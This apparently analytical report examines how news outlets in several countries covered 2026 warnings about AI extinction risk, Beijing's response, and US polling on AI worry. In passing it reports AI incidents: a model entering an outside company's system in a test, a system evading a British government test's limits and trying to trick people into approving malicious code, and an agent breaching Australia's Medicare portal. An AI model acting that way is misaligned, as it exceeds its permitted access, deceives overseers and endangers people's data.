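Prestigious newspapers may have more in common with one another than with the rest of the press in their own countries. A comparison by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, described by the University of Manchester, found that the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* and *Folha de S.Paulo* all presented AI as certain to change society in ways nobody could yet predict. All three also compared it with nuclear weapons or climate change, which brought existential fears into the coverage. Magalhães argues that treating AI as inevitable served the interests of large technology companies.

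Hallin and Mancini's classification of media systems places the United States and the Netherlands in different models and did not originally include Brazil. If media systems strongly shaped how journalists interpret AI, these newspapers should have differed more. But they are all well-known papers with educated readers, so the comparison provides little evidence about television or tabloids.

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) included less prestigious newspapers in *An Alien in the Newsroom*. They collected 1,682 headlines about AI from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany), covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The number of headlines rose from 273 before the release to 1,409 after it.

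They also scored each headline for "AI anxiety", their term for the impression that AI is an alien force beyond human control. The score combined nine features, including whether the headline presented AI as the one acting, mentioned a danger, or used the future tense. The *Manchester Evening News*, *The Guardian* and the *New York Times* had the highest average scores, and *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Le Monde* and *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish regional newspaper, had the lowest.

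The contrast between regional and national newspapers was larger. After ChatGPT's release, the average score rose by 61% in the regional newspapers and fell by 7% in the national ones. Where AI coverage grew most suddenly, it tended to become more anxious, perhaps because those newspapers had few reporters who knew the subject. *La Voz de Galicia* had already covered AI regularly and often tied it to local people and places, which is a form of domestication. This domestication may have helped keep the newspaper's score the lowest of the ten, even though the score rose after ChatGPT's release.

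The index is a rough measure because its features were only weakly correlated (a reliability score of 0.587, where researchers usually want at least 0.7). Some features, such as pronouns and easy wording, may also reflect a newspaper's language or house style more than anxiety. The high scores of the English-language newspapers are therefore weak evidence that English-speaking journalists are more alarmed.

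### What the samples miss

English-only searches probably make AI coverage in different countries look more alike than it is. The 27-country collection contains 549 articles from China, 253 from Germany and 42 from Taiwan, and none from Latin America. In countries where English is not the main language, English-language newspapers often write for foreigners, business people or a small elite. Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared news values and the influence of technology companies may make English-language outlets around the world resemble one another. Search terms may add to the problem. The six-country study took 31 of its 40 terms from common phrases in the *New York Times*, so it could have missed articles that used local names for AI systems.

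Paywalls affect which newspapers represent a country in a study. *The Guardian*, whose website is free to read, supplied 38% of the British articles in the six-country study. In the American sample, four business outlets (*Forbes*, *Fortune*, *Business Insider* and CNBC) published 30% of the articles. Differences between British and American coverage could therefore partly reflect differences between the left-leaning *Guardian* and the business press.

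The United States supplied 43% of the readable articles in the 27-country study and 64.5% of those analysed in the six-country study, so "global" averages lean towards American coverage. In the six-country study, this had little effect on the share of articles mentioning AI safety, which was 19.1% across all 12,385 articles and 18.0% when each country was given equal weight.

A topic's share of AI coverage can be mistaken for the attention it receives overall. Existential risk's share of all news is

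(AI's share of the news) × (share of AI articles that mention harm) × (share of those that mention existential risk)

In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, about 38% of AI articles discussed negative impacts, and 7.2% of those discussed existential risk. Assuming AI made up 3% of all news, existential risk would appear in about 0.08% of articles, or one in 1,200. A country with twice as much AI news could publish twice as many articles about extinction and still have the same 7.2%. The study did not measure AI's share of all news, so its figures do not show how prominent existential risk was in the news overall.

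### Does any study test the media system as the cause?

The best-supported difference between countries is in tone. Different research teams using different newspapers have found North American or European coverage more cautious than coverage in much of Asia and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman's result suggests that, for North America at least, the main cause is how journalists write about every subject, not only AI. That way of writing would then be a lasting norm, and so arguably part of the media system. But they compared four regions without measuring ownership, state control, party ties or public broadcasting, so they could not test whether any of these makes the news more negative.

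None of the other studies tests the media system as a cause either. Researchers mostly proposed their explanations, from journalistic culture to national politics, after counting the coverage, and Sanguinetti found that they seldom investigate how journalists produce AI news. One exception is a Canadian study in which Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge surveyed journalists as well as analysing articles. They argue that reporters' reliance on a small circle of industry experts kept controversy about AI from developing. The study is evidence of how Canadian newsrooms work, but it cannot explain national differences because it covers only one country.

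Adding measures of media systems to the 27-country study's data would not be enough to separate the effects of ownership, state control, party ties, public broadcasting and a domestic AI industry. Only ten countries had more than 1,000 readable articles, which is too few countries for that analysis, and at the overall rate 1,000 articles would contain only about 28 that mention existential risk. English is also a main language of news in most of the ten, which makes the effects harder to separate. Comparing public and commercial broadcasters within several countries would be more practical, because both would be reporting the same events under the same government.

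## How did the 2026 warnings fare outside the United States?

Foreign outlets reported Jacob Coxon's warning almost as soon as American ones did. He resigned on Tuesday 8 September, and by the end of the next day outlets in Canada, France, Germany, Denmark, India and China had covered the warning. Nobody has published a country-by-country count of this coverage, so a comparison has to rely on individual articles, mostly from free-to-read websites.

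Such articles can set limits on when coverage began and ended. If a German site ran the story on 9 September and returned to it on the 16th, German coverage began no later than the 9th and lasted at least a week, possibly much longer. A gap in the articles is very weak evidence of a gap in coverage. There is no reliable evidence on how prominently *Le Monde*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *The Guardian* or the *Asahi Shimbun* placed the story, or on how much airtime public broadcasters in Germany, France or Japan gave it.

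### The first two days

The earliest timed report from outside the United States is Stanciuc's, published at 07:33 Universal Time on 9 September by The Next Web, a technology site founded in the Netherlands. In France, *Intelligence artificielle : elle pourrait détruire l'Humanité d'ici 10 ans* (Chauvin, 2026) appeared on the general news portal Planet.fr at 08:45, and *Anthropic : un chercheur démissionne* (Rochefort, 2026) appeared on the technology site Clubic at 09:46. By 09:50 a Quebec broadcaster was carrying *Elles «jouent avec nos vies»* (2026), a French-language report by the news agency Agence France-Presse. At 09:52 the Chinese business site Huxiu reposted *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职* (Yin, 2026) from a WeChat account.

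All five appeared before Axios published VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Axios published it at 6:04 a.m. New York time, so European and Chinese editors were awake earlier.

The first known German-language report is Euronews' *Spiel mit unserem Leben* (2026), published at 11:26 Universal Time. The news channel ntv followed two and a half hours later with *Wir glauben wirklich, dass KI alle Menschen töten könnte* (2026), and its sister channel RTL with *Anthropic-Forscher tritt zurück* (2026), which has an identical introduction. In Denmark, the tabloid B.T. published *AI-forsker siger op* (Thomsen, 2026) that evening.

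Coverage in South Korea and Japan seems to have come later. Ryu (2026), *'AI, 10년 안에 우리 모두 죽일 수도'…앤트로픽 연구원의 경고*, appeared in the regional daily *Busan Ilbo* early on 10 September and opened with a comparison to the *Terminator* films. The Japanese commercial broadcaster TBS published TBS NEWS DIG's *「AI開発競争で人類滅亡も」米アンソロピックの研究者が退職* (2026) that afternoon, more than 18 hours after Huxiu's article.

Of twenty reports published outside the United States from 9 to 11 September, only two ran under a news agency's name, both AFP's, though some of the others may have used agency material without crediting it. American sources supplied most of the facts. Yin relied on the *Wall Street Journal*, and in Taiwan Tseng's *AI真的會「殺死人類」？* (2026) combined the *Journal* with Axios. Thomsen drew on Coxon's posts on X, as did Kanchwala's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* (2026) in India's *Free Press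 Journal*.

Foreign coverage changed some details. Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade, and his colleague Evan Hubinger of the next ten years. Chauvin's headline attributes Hubinger's ten-year horizon to Coxon, who had resigned, a mistake American television also made. A list of key facts above an AFP report in The Korea Times (2026), *'Gambling with our lives'*, attributes Hubinger's personal estimate to Anthropic. In RTL's headline, AI is gambling with our lives, although Coxon had accused the companies of doing so.

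In Japan, the Communist Party's daily newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, dropped the word "could" from Coxon's warning, while TBS kept it. Akahata's *「超知能」ＡＩが“人類滅亡招く”* (2026) reported Coxon as warning that superintelligence would bring about human extinction by the end of the 2020s.

### Seven countries compared

The table gives the earliest and latest known reports from September, so coverage in each country lasted at least that long. "Unknown" means there is no evidence either way.

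| Country | Earliest known report | Route | Where it appeared | Domestic voices | Local angle | Latest known report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Unknown | Unknown | National television and business press | Unknown | Several available, use unknown | 29 September |
| Ireland | 17 September | National newspaper | Business section, then a media column | A columnist | Unknown | 22 September |
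| Germany | 9 September | Pan-European outlet, then a text shared by two channels | Business, later science | Unknown | None in the headlines | Late September |
| France | 9 September | Websites' own reporters | Society and technology sections | Unknown | None in the headlines | About 16 September |
| China | 9 September | *Wall Street Journal*, through a WeChat account | Technology sites, later state media | Foreign ministry, state newspaper | Rivalry with the United States | 15 September |
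| India | 9 September | Posts on X, later an agency | Technology, later business | Unknown | None in the headlines | 17 September |
| Japan | 10 September | Television, later an agency | International news | None on TBS | None on TBS | 29 September |

None of these outlets is known to have led a national newscast with the warnings, as NBC and ABC did. The sections they ran in suggest how editors saw the story. TBS and *Busan Ilbo* filed it under international news, as an American event. French sites treated it as a technology or society story, and ntv first put it under business. A section label doesn't show how high on the page a story appeared, though.

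Japan gives the clearest evidence about who gets quoted, because the TBS report is short and quotes nobody Japanese. Besides Coxon, it quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop feuding and agree on a joint pace. It also connects the warning to Anthropic's disclosure the previous day that one of its models had entered an outside company's system during a test in January and could have seen personal data there. This was the fourth such case Anthropic had made public.

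British editors had more local material than most. *L'IA "pourrait nous tuer d'ici la fin de la décennie"* (Colinmaire, 2026) calls Coxon British, and ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) traces his interest in the subject to an Oxford preparatory school, where he came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Tseng mentions an Anthropic system that got around the limits of a British government test and tried to trick people into approving malicious code. London-based Google DeepMind was also losing researchers. One of them, Bilal Chughtai, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time might be running out, according to *Un chercheur en IA Google démissionne et met en garde*, on the French site Developpez.

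It is unknown whether British newspapers used any of this. The known British examples are the BBC's *Newsnight*, whose guest on the subject was US senator Bernie Sanders, and a *Financial Times* report about Anthropic at the end of the month.

### How long the story lasted

In Germany, ntv kept the subject going for at least a week by changing the kind of article it ran. Its first report, on 9 September, covered the resignation. On 13 September, *Die KI-Riesen stecken in einem gefährlichen Teufelskreis* (Vogel, 2026) analysed the competition between the companies. The line above its headline was adapted from the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published a year earlier.

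On the 16th, prompted by the resignation, Stoppel (2026) used a thought experiment in *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* to explain how a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. The line above the headline alludes to Bostrom's example, more than twenty years old, of an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything, including people, to make more of them.

The Irish Times published *Will AI kill us all?* (2026) on 17 September, after American coverage had peaked. Five days later, Linehan's column in the same newspaper, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026), discussed the coverage itself and complained that it left readers without enough answers. Bode described the American story as being in its tail end at around the same time. The story may therefore have lasted about as long in Ireland as in the United States, although two articles are weak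 evidence.

India's *Free Press Journal* was still covering the story on 17 September, when it published a profile, *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). The profile adds that Coxon had moved from training models to safety research only a week before he resigned, but it relies on his posts on X and interviews with American news outlets.

The subject returned to the news in Japan on 29 September, when AFP's *米アンソロピック、IPO目論見書でAIの「人類壊滅リスク」警告* (2026) relayed the *Financial Times*' report that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors of catastrophic risks to humanity. The warning gave editors something new and official to report, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than the headline suggests, because a prospectus lists what could go wrong and investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk.

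### What Beijing said and what Chinese outlets printed

Chinese commercial outlets reported the warnings in detail for several days before the government commented. Yin's article reports Coxon's accusation that both companies are gambling with people's lives, his fear that the situation could be out of control by the end of 2027, and his view that new Chinese competitors made companies more likely to compromise on safety. It also includes his complaint that engineers are building this technology on their MacBooks in San Francisco, when the Manhattan Project at least had desert bunkers.

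On 10 September the technology outlet ifanr went further, listing seven insiders who had issued warnings within four days and translating what they wrote, in *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026). Several of the article's links lead to X, which China blocks, so most Chinese readers could easily see only the translations.

Chinese state media became prominent once Dario Amodei brought China into the argument. In an essay of 12 September, he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous for the world, asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and said that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* attacked the essay the next day, Castillo and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

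Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the slowdown on 14 September, and news reports presented his answer differently. Castillo and Chan present it as a reply to the demand for curbs on China. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, presents it as a reply to company heads who want to slow AI down and does not mention the chip restrictions. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, Wu and Cao's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), Guo said that spreading "threat narratives" serves nobody's interest.

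"Threat narratives" is a more ambiguous phrase than "fear-mongering". Chinese officials have long complained about foreigners who describe China as a threat, so Guo may have been rejecting Amodei's picture of China as much as the idea that AI could kill everyone. A reader of the English report would naturally assume Guo meant the idea about AI.

Guo took a softer tone the next day. According to Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), a Bloomberg reporter asked him to explain his answer and to say how China judged the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. He replied that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve measures to prevent loss of control. He did not specifically assess the risk of biological weapons, but pointed to a new version of China's AI safety governance framework, which Chinese authorities had published the day he condemned fear-mongering.

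Unlike President Trump, who denied the danger, the Chinese government accepted that AI could escape control. It rejected the idea that a few countries or companies could solve the problem alone and wanted the United Nations to take the lead. It also had a diplomatic reason to moderate its tone, since Trump and Xi Jinping planned to discuss AI governance at a meeting on 24 September.

Chinese outlets kept close to the official wording when they reported this second answer. The financial news outlet Yicai published the full text at 18:34 in *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), crediting state television. Guancha reported the answer 17 minutes later, and Xinhua followed about two hours after that with *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (Shao and Wu, 2026). Xinhua attributed the question only to "a reporter", so its readers could not tell that an American news organisation had prompted the clarification.

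The official answers and the earlier commercial articles are compatible. Huxiu and ifanr were writing about the failings of American companies, a subject Chinese officials had little reason to suppress. An article quoting Chinese engineers with the same fears about Chinese models would be a much better test of how far commercial outlets can go, but no such article is known from that week.

### A second trigger at the United Nations

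In late September Sam Altman and Amodei spoke at a session of the UN Security Council. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had addressed the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. But Altman and Amodei led the two companies that Coxon had accused, and they spoke less than a month after he resigned.

The Council session should have attracted foreign coverage more easily than Coxon's resignation. The resignation story began on an American social network and in an American newspaper. The Council met on a known date, in front of diplomats from many countries, at the time of year when heads of government and the reporters who travel with them gather in New York for the General Assembly. Schmidt and colleagues found that climate conferences, which are similar events, raised coverage in many countries at once.

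It also gave some countries a speaker of their own. In 2026 the Council's members included Britain, France and China, which have permanent seats, and Denmark and Pakistan, which had temporary ones. Germany, Ireland, India, Japan and Australia were not members. If having a domestic speaker helps a foreign story get into the news, coverage should have risen more in the member countries than in the others. Researchers could test this by using the same search terms in every country and separately counting stories that quote the country's own ambassador.

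*Der Spiegel*, the German news magazine, compared the speakers with arsonists. An arsonist's fire is real, so the comparison accepts the danger and blames the people describing it. The magazine therefore disagrees both with Trump, who called the danger a hoax, and with critics who think the companies exaggerate it to sell their products. The comparison is also harsher than ntv's coverage two weeks earlier, in which Vogel described the companies as caught in a vicious circle and allowed that many of the people in them had the best intentions.

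One magazine does not represent the European press, and there is no comparable evidence on how newspapers in Britain, France or Ireland framed the session. The session's effect would also be hard to measure, because the planned meeting between Trump and Xi, the *Financial Times* report on Anthropic's prospectus and a White House meeting with AI executives all fell within about a week of one another.

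### Australia and the Medicare portal

Foreign news competes badly with domestic news, and journalists can deal with this by domesticating it. In a 1991 study of television news, Michael Gurevitch, Mark Levy and Itzhak Roeh argued that broadcasters around the world use much the same pictures and events but fit them into stories their own audiences already understand.

Australian news media had an unusually strong local angle on the warnings. In November 2026, the Australian technology publication Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June and that the government had not learned of it until September. Medicare is the country's near-universal public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

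For an Australian editor, the breach had the same advantages over a forecast as the Hugging Face break-in had, and readers already knew the victim. The delay in telling the government was a second story, about whether OpenAI could be trusted, and the prime minister had to respond to it. Newspapers could report all this to readers who had no opinion about superintelligence or who thought talk of extinction was absurd.

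This also makes the case weak evidence about forecasts. Domestication may turn a story about human extinction into one about medical records, so that Australian readers learn a lot about data security but nothing about whether AI might escape control. Articles about the debate over new laws that followed the breach may also mention extinction only in passing or leave it out.

A comparison with New Zealand could separate the two effects. The countries share a language, news agencies and some media owners, but the portal was Australian. In an invented example, stories that mention extinction through AI rise from 0.1% to 0.6% of news coverage in Australia between August and late September, and from 0.1% to 0.4% in New Zealand. The American warnings affected both countries, so the rise in New Zealand is an estimate of what would have happened in Australia anyway. The extra rise that the breach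 may explain is

(0.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.2 percentage points

This would probably be an underestimate, because New Zealand's newspapers report on Australia and would also have covered the breach. Running the same calculation on data security stories would show whether the breach mainly increased coverage of that more closely related subject.

### Do media systems explain the differences?

Of the four predictions drawn from research on media systems, the one about state direction fits the evidence best, but only partly. It doesn't explain why Huxiu and ifanr published long, alarming articles four or five days before the ministry spoke, with no sign of official encouragement. The later reports on Guo's answers fit the prediction much better. At least in this case, the Chinese state seems to have controlled how outlets reported its own position more closely than how they reported an American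 scandal.

The prediction about party-aligned outlets did badly in Japan, though the test was very small. *Shimbun Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and TBS, a commercial broadcaster, reported the resignation within a day of each other, and both treated it as a serious warning. *Akahata* did not take *Jacobin*'s line that the warnings were a sales pitch. This fits the research on climate coverage, which found that newspapers with different politics gave the subject similar amounts of space, but it fits less well with the suggestion that politics affects their verdicts.

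Nobody can yet test the predictions about commercial competition and public broadcasting. Measuring how sharply coverage peaked would require daily counts, and the known articles give only dates. The known examples also come mostly from commercial sites, so a fair test would have to include ARD and ZDF in Germany, NHK in Japan and the BBC.

Language explains only part of why the story reached some countries sooner than others. French and Chinese reports came out before Axios published in English, even though translation should have slowed them down. Chinese readers also seem to have had the news most of a day before Japanese readers, though both needed a translation. This is probably because Huxiu reposts from fast-moving specialist accounts, while TBS is a general broadcaster. Some outlets ran the story untranslated, including Morocco's French-language *La Nouvelle Tribune*, which published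 it in English as El Khyat (2026), *I Quit Anthropic. AI Could Literally Kill Us*.

Dependence on American news is a stronger rival explanation. It explains why the early reports used the same posts, the same two researchers and often the same quotation as a headline. It also affects what a story is about. On 14 September *The New Indian Express* ran the Associated Press report on Beijing's reply in its business section, and in Pakistan The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) told the story the same way. Indian and Pakistani readers therefore met Amodei's essay mainly as a quarrel between the United States and China, and neither headline mentions a danger to India or Pakistan.

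When a single newsroom translates its own article, this dependence can look like independent interest. The page for Euronews' article on Trump's "hoax" remark lists versions in 13 languages. An archive that counts articles by language would record one reporter's story as 13, and a researcher using it might conclude that Hungarian and Portuguese editors had each decided the subject mattered. RTL and ntv create the same problem on a smaller scale.

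Dependence on American reports cannot explain the differences in coverage, however, because Chinese, Australian and Japanese editors all had access to the same ones. The Chinese government answered Amodei because he had named China, and Australia's prime minister had a breach to explain. Japan had no such stake, and TBS reported the warnings as foreign news. This pattern is closer to the climate research, in which political conflict at home predicted attention better than vulnerability did, than to any of the predictions about ownership or public broadcasting. But it is based on only three countries and on the articles that happen to be known from each.

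## Does coverage change what the public worries about?

By the end of September 2026, after three weeks of warnings in the news, nearly three-quarters of Americans told pollsters they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Yet when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about one in a hundred mentions technology of any kind. Since the Chapel Hill study, agenda-setting research has mostly examined which problems people name as most important, so widespread worry about AI does not show that coverage has put it on the public agenda.

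### Worry and priority

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Even if everyone in that 6% expected extinction, more than three-quarters of the voters who expected it left AI out of their top two. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found in an April survey that only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterm elections.

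These voters' answers can be consistent if they think extinction is likely but far off. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Voters may also doubt that any candidate could prevent it. And people can be very worried about many things at once, but have to choose between them when asked about their priorities.

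Answers about the danger itself vary widely with the wording of the question. In August 2023, 76% of 1,001 registered voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Earlier that year, Quinnipiac University asked people to choose between AI threatening humanity and helping it, and 54% chose the threat, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Few people can rule out that something could eventually happen, and people who say they are "concerned" may think extinction is probable or only that it would be terrible.

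People also readily say yes to questions like these. In a survey from the same month, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion.

For its July 2026 poll, Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 adults and asked them to name "the most important problem facing this country today" without offering a list. People could give more than one answer. Of those interviewed, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 11% the cost of living. Less than 0.5% gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology".

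People may still care about an issue that scores low here. After decades of coverage, climate change, pollution and the environment together got only 1% in the same poll. Gallup's category probably also misses some worry about AI, since a person who fears losing work to a machine may answer "jobs". Still, people's answers do change after big events. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April, presumably because of the war with Iran, and was back to 3% by July.

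### Before and after the resignation

Coxon resigned on 8 September, and three American poll series allow some comparison of answers before and after that date. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* gives monthly results up to September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, repeats a question whose earlier results appear in HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September.

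| Answer | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Technology is the most important problem | Gallup | 1% (August 2026) | 1% (September 2026, interviews from 1 September) |

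None of these shows a clear effect of the September coverage. The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the question began in March, but each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin on the difference between two polls is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

and the rise was only 3. The one large change, Quinnipiac's 11-point increase, came between 2025 and March 2026, when forecasts of extinction rarely led the news. Gallup's September interviews began a week before the resignation, so some people answered before the story broke, which makes this the weakest of the three comparisons. The share naming technology had already reached 1% in August, up from less than 0.5% between May and July, but in a sample of 1,200 that change could involve only a handful of people.

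These questions are not about extinction, and someone can come to fear superintelligence without changing their mind about whether AI is useful at work. The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked about human survival, and 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten it (38% very, 35% somewhat). In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had found 80% concerned, but that question was about AI in general, so the 7-point difference may not reflect a fall in concern.

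Other September and October polls also lack an earlier answer to the same question, so they can't show whether coverage raised public worry. CBS News' survey *Will AI harm humans?* found on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, as *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported on 8 October.

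Wording also affects support for remedies. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, only 30% chose to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47% preferred to slow down.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race has the longest history. In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults said they were concerned, 3 points fewer than in April. A survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024, with nearly the same wording, found 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern therefore seems to have declined for over a year after the extinction statement of May 2023, as Downs would have expected, and any later rise started from below the 2023 level.

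AI did not become a leading election issue. By April, it ranked 29th of 39 issues in a poll covered by Gizmodo, although it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. On 29 October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. No known poll from November or December repeats any of these questions, so it is unclear whether the worry seen in September lasted.

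### Other countries

The best international data on public priorities predate the warnings. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the economy came first overall, with a median of 23%, while Americans most often named politics, which led in only eight other countries. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) concludes that people's daily experience shapes these answers more than external indicators do. This suggests that forecasts are unlikely to change the answers, because people have not experienced what is being forecast.

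YouGov was quick to ask Britons about extinction. Its *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), dated 10 September, asked whether this was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". The answers are not comparable with the American ones, because people's worry about a disaster doesn't always match how realistic they think it is. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same month. A comparison would need one question, translated carefully and asked in several countries before and after a surge in coverage, and no known poll has done this for extinction.

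### The growing gap between the parties

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. The interviews may have taken place before Coxon resigned, since the article's number falls between those of YouGov articles on a poll from late August and a poll from 18–21 September.

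The parties also differed over AI well before the warnings. Around March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults, conducted between 17 February and 20 March, in which 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

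In one 2023 poll, the partisan gap ran the other way. Business Insider reported that 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters thought AI posed risks to civilisation, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump's. The two polls asked different questions and the matching percentages are a coincidence, but each poll asked both groups of voters the same question. Another 2023 poll, in which 76% saw a threat, found Democrats and Republicans only 3 points apart.

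Members of both parties still mostly agree that a risk exists. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. They disagree about how serious the risk is, and pollsters who ask only whether there is one will miss almost all of that division. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

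The gap between Democrats and Republicans already existed in March, so Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September can't explain it. They could have widened it by reassuring Republicans, but only asking the same question in late August and late September would show whether they did. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. Saad notes that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most midterm issues, perhaps because supporters of the party out of power tend to think the country is in worse shape.

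Partisan sorting, in which people bring their party and their opinions into line, is another possibility. Some people may do this only by changing what they call themselves. Suppose 420 of 1,000 liberals and 450 of 1,000 conservatives are worried about AI. If 190 worried conservatives start calling themselves liberals, and 190 unworried liberals start calling themselves conservatives, worry rises to 61% among liberals and falls to 26% among conservatives, though nobody has changed their mind about AI. YouGov found a fall of only 1 point among conservatives, so switches between these two groups can't account for the rise among liberals. Worried moderates could have started calling themselves liberals, though, and only a survey that interviews the same people repeatedly could rule that out.

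### The headline experiments

Unlike polls, experiments can control who sees which news. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the headline experiments described earlier with participants in the United States and Britain, and published them in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. According to the university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about catastrophe increased fear of catastrophe, so coverage can change what people worry about. Concern about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, did not fall and remained much higher than concern about catastrophe.

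How much weight the second result can bear depends on how small a fall the experiments could have detected. Suppose the 10,800 participants divided evenly into three experiments with three groups each, or 1,200 people per group, and about half of each group was concerned about a given harm. The 95% margin on the difference between two groups would then be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,200) ≈ 0.04

or 4 points. One experiment could therefore miss a fall of 2 or 3 points, while all three together would have a margin of about 2.3 points. A large distraction effect is very unlikely on these assumptions, but a small one is possible.

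The same experiment might give a different result during a surge in coverage like that of September 2026, because many participants would already have seen the story. In a hypothetical example, the first extinction story a person sees raises the chance that they are worried by 10 points, and later ones have no effect. If 20% of people have already seen such a story, showing one to a random group raises worry by 8 points. If 69% have seen one, the measured effect falls to about 3 points, although coverage has by then raised worry across the whole population by about 7 points instead of 2. The 69% figure is the share who told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. An experiment run only during the surge would therefore make extinction stories appear to have little effect.

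Weeks of coverage could also have effects that a few headlines can't. People might grow more worried with each story or tire of the subject, and the president's denial could turn some of them against the warning. Participants in the experiments also answered separately about each risk, so they could express worry about all of them. If they had to choose, extinction could still displace bias or job losses, most likely during a surge in coverage.

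The only evidence from after the September surge is a Quinnipiac University Poll, taken after three weeks of stories about machines escaping control. In it, 52% of people said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's result, but there is no earlier reading to show whether the 33% had grown.

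### Other reasons for worry to rise

Coverage and worry can rise together because editors respond to their audience. Quinnipiac's figures had already worsened by March 2026, six months before the networks led with extinction, and editors may have sensed that viewers were ready for the story. The worry then added to coverage of the danger, as Reuters, CBS, the Associated Press and Politico all published polls on AI within about a month of the resignation.

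Researchers can try to separate the two directions by checking which comes first. With weekly figures, they would estimate

worry this week = a + b × (worry last week) + c × (coverage last week)

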